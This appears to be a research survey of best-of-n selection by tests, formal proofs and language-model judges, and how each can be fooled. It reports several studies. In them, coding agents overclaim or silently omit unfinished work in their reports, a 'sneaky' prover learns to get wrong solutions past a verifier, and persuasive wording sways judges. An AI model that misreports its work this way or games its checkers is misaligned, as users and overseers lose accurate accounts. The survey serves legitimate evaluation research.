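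The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human contributors normally get. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models could do considerably better. Passing the tests was still informative, because in a small check of patches that had failed, the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. Selecting by tests therefore makes mergeable code more common, but it does not favour a clean passing patch over a messy one.

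A maintainer's decision to merge a fix doesn't show that it is correct either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse. The tests accompanying 28 of the fixes were also run on the old code. For 17 of those fixes, the old code passed too, so passing the tests could not show that the fix had worked.

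Reviewers seem to want more than a passing result from AI-written code. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), developers rated how willing they were to accept a change without asking for further explanation once it had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written versions than human-written ones, and 21 were more willing. If explanations influence whether people accept code, their accuracy matters, and unit tests do not check it.

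### What the agent tells the user

Suppose each of the three leap-year programs comes with the message "All tests pass." If the system picks a program at random without running the tests, the user gets B a third of the time, and the message is false. The user gets A another third of the time, and the message is true but wrongly suggests that the function works for every year. Selecting by the tests removes B and its false message, but it raises the chance of a true but misleading message from a third to a half. The chance of getting C rises by the same amount.

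C would get the same test score if its message were franker and warned, for example, that nobody had tested years like 1900. Test-based selection therefore removes false claims about the tests it runs but not misleading claims about the program. It would reward misleading claims only if they tended to accompany programs that pass more often.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports sampled from real sessions between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the record of what the agent had done, and another checked the results. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

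The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent ran 225 tests, all of which passed, and reported "Done". But it had sent the changes to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked, so the pull request was still out of date. In another, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and told the user that it should start normally, but the plugin hung when the user tried it. The test results were real in both cases, but they did not support the broader claim.

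In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) counted silent omissions separately from false claims. They asked 12 models to review three collections of code files and two of documents, and checked which files each agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

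The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, shows how many of the remaining reports would be misleading if a perfect filter removed every false claim of a full review.

| Model | Claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap | Misleading after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |
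| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% | 88% |

A filter that rejected reports only for false claims would work well for Opus 5, which either claimed too much or admitted the gap. It would do little for Grok-4.6, whose misleading reports mostly omitted the gap, so a lot of selective disclosure would get through.

Selecting reviews by the number of defects found would favour complete reviews, but among incomplete ones it might prefer those that don't mention the unopened files. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects, compared with 42.0% for agents that left some unopened without saying so and 76.8% for those that admitted it. However, these figures combine different tasks, and agents admitted gaps more often when reviewing mathematical proofs, where the defects were harder to find.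 The figures therefore don't show which of several reviews of the same files this method would select.

Agents may also overclaim more in long reviews than in short jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small coding tasks with a shortcut that made the job look finished. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice.

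Admissions of failure appear to be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked coding agents to build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Test-based selection would probably discard many of those 21, because unfinished work tends to fail tests. Users would then see more claims of completion, a larger share of them true, but few admissions that something was missing.

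Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the code. Their proposed evaluation pairs the same work with an overstated report, an accurate one and an over-hedged one. All three earn the same credit for the work, but the accurate report should score highest for reporting. They include the over-hedged report because a score such as factual precision, which penalises only false claims, favours leaving things out.

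They also built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Without the detector's detailed guidance, the same underlying model caught 60%. In one false alarm, the agent reported that an installation had created a file. The records supported this, but the detector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. If the detector were used for selection, such false alarms would favour reports that claim less, as a fact-checker's mistaken rejections do.

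## Selecting by formal proof

Unlike a test suite, a formal proof can cover every input a program might receive, or every case of a mathematical claim, and a computer can check it with almost no risk of accepting an invalid proof. But the proof is about a statement in a formal language, while users ask questions and read answers in ordinary language. Selecting by proof does not check that the formal statement matches the user's question, or that the answer the user reads matches what was proved.

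### How a proof checker decides

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of proof that David Hilbert proposed about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement must be an axiom or follow from earlier ones, so a statement B that is not an axiom may appear only after some statement A and the statement "A implies B". Checking this takes no judgement, but proofs have so many steps that people generally leave it to software, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

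In Lean, a small component called the kernel checks proofs. The model writes a formal statement and a proof, Lean expands the proof into basic steps, and the kernel accepts it only if every step is valid. The selector must also reject proofs that add their own axioms or contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument.

A verifier like this makes large batches very effective. If the generator finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts, 500 independent attempts include at least one valid proof about 99% of the time. With a perfect checker, the user gets no answer the other 1% of the time. A verifier with a 5% false-accept rate would pass about five wrong candidates for every right one, so it would give a wrong answer about five times in six.

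Lean's false-accept rate is close to zero, but bugs can still let an invalid proof through. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel and an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

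The episode led to a dispute about whether a second checker is useful. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

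By October, Lean came with four extra checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker that would let it accept a contradiction, but not bugs in the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner, who supervised that work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

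### From the question to the answer

An assistant that backs its answer with a proof needs three things to be right, and the checker scores only one of them.

| What has to hold | How it can fail | Does the proof checker test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The proof establishes the formal statement | A step is invalid | Yes |
| The formal statement matches the question | It is weaker than the question or about something else | No |
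| The prose matches the formal statement | It claims more, or leaves out a condition | No |

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a formal statement can fail to match the question. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a natural-looking Lean version applies to all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it would pass the kernel's check.

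The prose can also claim more than the formal statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 theorems with code came with files that do not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" next to the title could easily assume that it did.

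A proof in ordinary language may not match its formal counterpart either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They found that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. Lean's check still verifies the formal theorem, but it does not verify the written proof, which is the one most people will read.

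### A sorting program that doesn't sort

A specification can be too weak even when every requirement in it is correct. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The table adds one requirement at a time and shows, at each step, a useless program that meets all the requirements so far.

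| Requirement added | Useless program that still passes | Its output for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| It is as long as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains only numbers from the input | Repeat the first number | 3, 3, 3 |
| It contains each number as often as the input does | None | – |

A unit test with the input 3, 1, 2 would reject all three useless programs because it compares the whole output, while the proof checks only the stated property. The test covers only one list, though, and the proof covers every possible list, so using both would catch errors that either alone would miss.

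The weakest specification requires only that the output be in order, so a real sorting program and a program that always returns an empty list both satisfy it. A tie-break that favours short programs would select the one that returns an empty list. The assistant could then truthfully tell the user, "I have proved that the output is in order for every possible input." Most users would take this to mean that the program sorts their list.

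### How often translation changes the meaning

In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, including standards and regulations. They warn that a solver's guarantee applies to the formula it received, not to the sentence a person wrote. If a model mistranslates the sentence, the system can issue what they call a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider this worse than no certificate, because it survives scrutiny that an unsupported answer would not.

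Their example of a claim that needs careful translation is "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." A formal version has to specify the population, the dates, the measure and the edition of the statistics. If the rate fell from 5.0% to 4.5%, the claim is true as a relative change and a checker could confirm the arithmetic, but someone who read it as a fall of ten percentage points would be badly mistaken.

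Kekatos and colleagues found no study that measured this kind of mistranslation in fact-checking, but researchers have measured it in mathematics. For *ReForm* (2025), a system that translates mathematics problems into Lean, experts checked the human-written formal statements in two standard benchmarks and found errors of meaning in 16.4% of those in miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. Human reviewers judged 13.9% of ReForm's own translations incorrect for miniF2F and 30.6% for ProofNet, slightly lower error rates than those of the benchmarks. Current models may well do better.

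Translation mistakes are often small. The annotation rules for *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) list swapped roles, changed numbers, misplaced "all" or "not", and possibilities stated as facts. Changing "the drug may cause bleeding" to "the drug causes bleeding" would be a mistake of the last kind. Annotators also check separately whether every key claim in the source has a formal counterpart, because a translation could omit the risk of bleeding and still be accurate about everything it includes.

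Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, point out that translation is harder because a mathematical statement takes part of its meaning from the surrounding text and from unwritten conventions, such as whether the natural numbers include zero. Their benchmark therefore supplies the context and, where needed, the assumptions behind one reading. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often models mistranslate ordinary questions.

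Some evaluations score the translation separately. *MathAtlas* (2026) counts a formal statement as correct only if Lean accepts it and it means the same as the original. Lean can check the first condition exactly, but the second needs language-model judges or human reviewers, as *Beyond Compilation* (2026) notes. An assistant that selects by both conditions can therefore choose a wrong translation when a judge or reviewer makes a mistake.

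### Which mistranslations survive

Trying to prove a formal statement exposes some mistakes in its translation. Xena describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, there is no known claim that anyone has checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a serious mistake in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

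Requiring a proof does not catch a formal statement that is too weak, because such a statement is true and often easier to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) similarly distinguishes catching false statements from the harder task of spotting "true-but-wrong" ones. If the generator writes its own formal statement for each candidate, selection can strongly favour the weak ones. In this invented example, the system picks at random among the candidates with a valid proof.

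| Formal statement | Share of candidates | Chance of a valid proof | Share of returned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the question | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| Mistranslated and false | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistranslated, true but too weak | 15% | 60% | 56% |

Selection removes the false statements but raises the share of weak ones from 15% to 56%. The share rises because any proved statement gets full marks, however weak it is. This happens even though the checker makes no mistakes here and no one wants to mislead the user.

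A developer can remove this reward by fixing the formal statement before the generator starts and rejecting any candidate that changes it. All candidates then have to prove the same statement, so reviewers have only one translation to check. But if that translation is too weak, every returned proof will share the fault, no matter how many candidates the system samples.

### Checking financial figures

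Questions about company accounts are easier to formalise than most because the figures come from official filings and the formulas are well known. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents a verifier for answers to these questions. A language model first identifies the figures, period and formula the question needs. The system then takes the figures from tagged data in the filing and the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, without using the candidate answer. The Z3 solver then checks whether the answer agrees with the calculation, allowing for rounding, and VeriFin accepts the answer, rejects it or abstains.

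In one example, Apple's filing for 2025 lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration. Operating expenses should therefore total $62,151 million, and VeriFin would reject an answer of $61,251 million even if its explanation were fluent.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 92 of the main benchmark's 600 questions incorrectly. VeriFin accepted none of those answers, while the other verifiers accepted between 6 and all 92. Kekatos and colleagues misreport this result as VeriFin accepting none of 600 incorrect claims. The six models that Hall and colleagues tested gave a total of 1,375 wrong answers to these questions, and VeriFin accepted none of them.

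VeriFin accepted more of Qwen3-30B's answers than a language-model judge did, and with fewer errors. It accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while the judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong. The benefit was smaller with a stronger generator, GPT-5.5, which got only three of the 600 questions wrong. The judge accepted just one of those wrong answers, whereas VeriFin rejected 37 correct ones. On two other question sets, the judge accepted 9 and 31 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers. VeriFin again accepted none, but it abstained on 30% and 20% of the questions.

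These benchmarks suit VeriFin unusually well. Hall and colleagues built the main one from calculation rules that companies include in their filings. VeriFin also uses these rules, and 19 of the 59 financial measures on its list are specific to one of the other two benchmarks. It might do worse on less tidy questions.

VeriFin rejected some correct answers because of faulty translations, which could also harm best-of-n selection. In one case, the system compared a correct figure for 2025 with data for 2026. With many candidates, the same mistake would reject every correct answer and accept any candidate that happened to give the 2026 figure. More sampling would make such a candidate more likely to turn up, as it did when Rao and colleagues planted false reference answers in mathematics problems. Hall and colleagues tested one answer per question, so their results don't measure this risk.

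VeriFin also checks only the number, so an answer could call Apple's $62,151 million "lean" or "bloated", or leave out the previous year's $57,467 million, and get the same result.

### Sound conclusions that mislead

Even with a perfect translation, what people infer from a statement can differ from what it means. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) call a conclusion sound if it follows logically from true premises, and give examples of sound conclusions that are likely to mislead. Each statement in the table follows from the single fact that tariffs for France will rise by 10%.

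| Sound conclusion | What people tend to infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs will rise 10% for France or some other European countries. | Other countries may face a rise. |
| If interest rates don't fall, tariffs for France will rise 10%. | If rates do fall, tariffs won't rise. |
| Tariffs for France could rise 10%. | They might not rise. |

The first inference is unsupported, and the other two are false given the fact. In formal logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true, but people normally use "or" when they think either could be true. They usually say "could" only when they are unsure. Chan and colleagues based these predictions on earlier research in linguistics and psychology and did not test the sentences on readers.

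Kekatos and colleagues accept the argument. They distinguish soundness, which concerns what a statement means, from misleadingness, which depends on what a reader takes from it. They add that the problem matters less for arithmetic claims, but the drug example suggests otherwise, because a solver would confirm the misleading claim "It halves the risk of stroke".

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model lists n conclusions that people would probably draw from a statement, and a formal system checks each one against the known facts. The statement's score is

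(number of conclusions that the facts support) / n.

A reader told "It halves the risk of stroke" might conclude that the drug prevents many strokes and has no serious side effects. The facts support neither conclusion, so the answer scores 0. The fuller answer, that the drug prevents one stroke and causes three serious bleeds per 10,000 people, might lead a reader to conclude that few people benefit and that bleeds outnumber the strokes prevented. The facts support both conclusions, so this answer scores 1. Selecting by this score would remove the misleading answer if the model predicted readers' conclusions well. Chan and colleagues have not tested the method.

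Their score could also penalise honest caution. They note that people can reasonably infer from "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates" that it might not, even though this doesn't follow logically. They use this example to argue against rejecting every claim that fails a test of soundness, but their own score has the same problem. "The drug may cause serious bleeding" suggests that it may not, which a formal system could not derive from the warning alone, so an answer that included the warning might score lower than one that left it out.

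Chan and colleagues also consider whether users could inspect the logical derivation themselves. They reply that many people could not, and that asking a language model to inspect it would again require a model that recognises misleading statements. Another objection is that people who want to deceive prefer simple assertions to elaborate "if" and "or" sentences. They answer that a model optimised to get past a logical filter could learn to write the elaborate ones. Even without such learning, best-of-n selection will return a sound but misleading sentence whenever the generator writes one and the tie-break picks it.

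### The Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who withheld it from publication while they checked it. They accepted it in November.

The committee spent its time on what Lean could not check. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that a computer can determine whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem is the one announced. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues describe how they compared the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal account.

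This review found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. Lean could not detect this problem, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on.

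The proof covers only half of a famous prize problem. The other half is to prove the mass gap, meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November. An assistant that told a user "AI has settled Yang–Mills" would therefore mislead them, although the proof is correct. The true sentence "AI has proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, and a computer has checked the proof" might also mislead a user who knew about the prize and assumed that this was the whole problem. A third version could add that the proof builds on earlier human work and that the mass gap remains open. If all three came with the same Lean file, a proof checker would give them the same score.

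People can supply the missing context. Antipov (2026) wrote under the headline of *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, an explainer for Russian readers, that one puzzle in physics is still worth a million dollars. Douglas and colleagues argue that a group like theirs should wait a short, fixed time before releasing such a proof, so that an account of what it does and does not establish can come out with it. On 25 November they nevertheless released the rest of OpenAI's material, because physicists had not yet agreed on a policy. They marked every item as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of.

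## Selecting with language models as verifiers

Most questions people ask assistants come with no test suite or formal statement to prove, so the correctness score usually has to come from another language model. Rewording an answer can change its score even when the content stays the same. Recent judge models often give lower scores for rhetorical flourishes that older ones rewarded.

### What the score predicts

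Developers build an outcome verifier by collecting many attempted solutions, labeling each one right or wrong by its final answer, and training a model to predict the label. For a step-by-step verifier, people or software label each intermediate step, so the model can learn to give a lower score to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces these methods to work from 2021 and 2024 on mathematics problems. A prompted judge doesn't need this training and instead follows an instruction, such as to grade a solution's correctness from 0 to 5.

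Outcome verifiers often learn from pairs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, took a right solution z₁ and a wrong solution z₂ to the same problem x, and trained the verifier V to increase

log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training a verifier to score the right solution above the wrong one doesn't specify why the right one should score higher. If right solutions in the training data tend to have a tidy layout or a confident last line, the verifier can learn to give higher scores for those features. It then also gives higher scores to wrong solutions that have them.

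Step-by-step verifiers can also favour some correct solutions over others, depending on how the system combines the step scores. If it multiplies them, a solution with five steps that each score 0.98 gets 0.90, while one with twenty such steps gets 0.67. The system would then select the shorter solution even if every step in both were correct.

Language model judges have become much more accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labelled for objective correctness. GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched 67% of the labels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, matched 96%.

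Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judges, each a different combination of model, prompt and rating scale, whose accuracy averaged 96.5%. On items where nearly all the judges agreed, some erred only by accepting wrong answers, and others only by rejecting right ones. More detailed prompts made the judges stricter.

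*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In the same paper, AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scoring model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If half of the candidates are right, about 71% of the answers the first verifier accepts are right, compared with about 97% for AceMath. The comparison is rough because the AceMath figures come from tests with artificially corrupted answers.

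### Accuracy at the top of the scale

As with other graded scores, a judge's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy at the top of the scale. Iyengar gives an exact formula for judges that use a fixed set of marks. If the system breaks ties at random, the chance of returning a right answer from n candidates is

S = Σ (R_bⁿ − R_{b−1}ⁿ) × c_b, summed over all marks b.

Here R_b is the share of the generator's answers marked b or lower, and c_b is the share of answers marked exactly b that are right. The part in brackets is the chance that b is the highest mark in the batch. As n grows, S approaches the accuracy of answers with the highest mark the judge gives.

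In this invented example, a judge gives only three marks.

| Mark | Share of candidates | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 45% | 80% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% |

Answers marked 4 or 5 are right 77% of the time, compared with 20% for those marked 3. But a few wrong answers have everything the judge rewards, so they get a 5. Choosing the answer with the highest mark gives a right answer 49% of the time with one candidate, 71% with four, 63% with 16 and 51% with 64. If the system instead picked at random among the answers marked 4 or 5, its accuracy would keep rising towards 77% as the number of candidates grew.

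Real scores can fail in this way on one kind of question and work well on another. Using published data, Iyengar selected the answers with the top score from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the selected answer was right 86% to 93% of the time with batches of 4 to 64, compared with about 81% for selection by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% achieved with a single judge's verdict per candidate.

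### When more votes make things worse

Having several judges vote should cancel out their mistakes only if they make different ones. The eight judges in Iyengar's mathematics data often made the same mistakes, and at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers. Their verdicts come from a 2025 release, so current judges may do better.

Iyengar models a vote as repeated calls, each to a randomly chosen judge. If six of the eight judges accept a wrong answer, one call accepts it 75% of the time, but a majority of nine calls accepts it 95% of the time. If only two of the eight accept it, taking the majority of nine calls lowers its chance of acceptance from 25% to 5%. Voting therefore makes the verdict that most judges give more likely, whether or not it is right.

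Let T_k be the chance that a majority of k calls accepts a right answer and F_k the chance that it accepts a wrong one. As in the success formula for a single verdict, the chance of returning a right answer approaches the share of passing answers that are right, which is now

pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k),

where p is again the chance that a candidate is right. For a given p, this limit depends only on the ratio of F_k to T_k. Using k calls instead of one therefore lowers it exactly when

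F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1,

meaning that voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. An increase in false acceptances is not enough by itself, because true acceptances may increase by more.

The MATH-500 judges narrowly met the condition. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and that of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. If half the candidates are right, the limit falls from 64.7% to 64.1%. The eight extra calls per candidate lowered the limit on 61% of individual problems, but they hardly changed the average limit or the measured share of problems solved.

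The same approach worked on GPQA. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right answers by 7%. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), by contrast, repeated votes barely helped a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. A developer can check whether repeated votes help by having the judges score a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong.

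### Changing only the wording

To measure how rhetoric affects a correctness score, researchers have to change an answer's wording without changing its substance. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to math problems from six benchmarks, and people checked the results. Fourteen judges then graded each solution's correctness from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence.

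The sentences used seven techniques, none of which changed the mathematics. One was to claim that a mathematics expert had validated the solution, and another was to claim that about 93% of people agreed with it. Others flattered the judge or appealed to its past decisions. The table shows averages for four of the judges, calculated from the published results across all 42 combinations of technique and benchmark.

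| Judge | Average mark without persuasion | Average change | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.15 | +2.4% | +8.0% | −3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.51 | +1.5% | +3.4% | −0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.38 | +1.1% | +5.4% | −3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | −0.7% | +4.2% | −6.5% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge was vulnerable, but the average increase they report for each technique includes only the cases where the score rose. GPT-4o's score rose in 14 of the 42 combinations, and claiming that most people agreed lowered its score on all six benchmarks. Appealing to the judge's past decisions was the most effective technique overall.

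A small increase in score can change which of two closely scored responses is selected. When Qwen 2.5 14B compared pairs of solutions, adding a persuasive appeal to one solution raised its win rate from 36% to 42%. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped with some techniques but not others, and asking it to reason first tended to increase the bias.

An assistant is unlikely to write sentences addressed to a judge unless training has rewarded them. Ordinary candidates are more likely to differ in tone and length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested judges on both in October 2026. The judges included five current language models, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. A typical typed decision model costs about a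 thirty-seventh as much per judgement as a current language model, so it is attractive for scoring large batches.

In the tone test, both answers in each pair reached the correct result, but one was clearer. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When it rewrote the clearer answer, a typical typed decision model chose that answer 42% of the time, down from 99%. Emotional wording also swayed the current language-model judges.

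Invented citations also counted against an answer. Without citations, the median typed decision model chose the better answer in 66% of a separate set of pairs. This rose to 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation and fell to 41% when the better one did. All five current language models penalised padding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it.

These results suggest that selecting responses with a current judge would often reduce crude rhetoric. They may overstate the effect of tone, because an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, and a judge may be right to distrust an implausible citation. The judges were also choosing the better answer on six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, so their verdicts don't measure correctness alone. The slant that *JANUS* measured was much subtler than an angry tone, and a judge that penalises anger may not react to the word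 "just" in "just $8,900".

Adding another judge might not remove a reaction to wording that the judges share. Lukassen and colleagues found that largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of the typed decision models and the language models, with a correlation of 0.95.

Wording can also move a score without changing the verdict. When the tone, citations, claimed majority or order of the answers changed, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but shifted its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. A test that counts only changed verdicts would not detect these shifts, but they could change which candidate came first if a system ranked ten by this probability.

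The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested answers with added filler and found that three judges preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Both findings can hold because length in ordinary answers comes partly from useful content. All the judges in *Judging the Judges* preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, but a clinical note with one fact missing has no such obvious sign of a gap.

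Some questions have no agreed answer for a language model judge to recognise. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 court cases that had divided appeal judges and gave language models an argument for each side. Reversing the order of the two sides changed which side the model chose in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 58% with GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning.

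Substance had some influence, since a model arguing a side won more often when it had seen the arguments made in the real case, although the effect was usually small. Two law graduates agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 comparisons, so a verifier could learn little even from human labels. On such questions, a "correctness" score largely measures which case the judge finds stronger.

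### Correct solutions that people can't check

A model can give a correct answer with an explanation that few readers can follow. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible.

Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They did this reliably for the original model's solutions. After the model was trained with a reward that did not depend on readability, the contractors were slower and made more mistakes, especially on problems that the model could not solve consistently.

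To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game with three roles. A "helpful" prover tries to get the verifier to accept correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover tries to get it to accept wrong ones. Both provers are the same model with different prompts. The verifier, a much smaller model, tries to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the batch. The prover's reward is

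R = c × h × V′ if V′ > 0, and −1 otherwise.

c is +1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is +1 for the helpful prover and −1 for the sneaky one. If a wrong solution scores 0.5 above average, the sneaky prover gains 0.5 and the helpful prover loses 0.5. Either prover loses a full point for any solution that scores at or below average, so both have to be convincing.

Each round begins by training a new verifier on solutions that include wrong ones that earlier verifiers accepted. The provers then restart training against the new verifier. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and its errors became subtler.

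Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, it solved substantially more problems than the original model, and its solutions were about as easy to check. Contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, although that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. Solutions that convinced the small verifier seem to have convinced people as well, whether or not they were correct.

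The method worked when the verifier's initial training took between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used for the prover's. Solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover, and training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller.

The more readable model was less accurate, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the true loss may be smaller, because their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. The experiment covered only easy problems with fairly standard solutions.

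### Separating the answer from the explanation

Kim and Lee use separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. They first train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and it is rewarded only if it keeps the solver's final answer. A sneaky version of the translator receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

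| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
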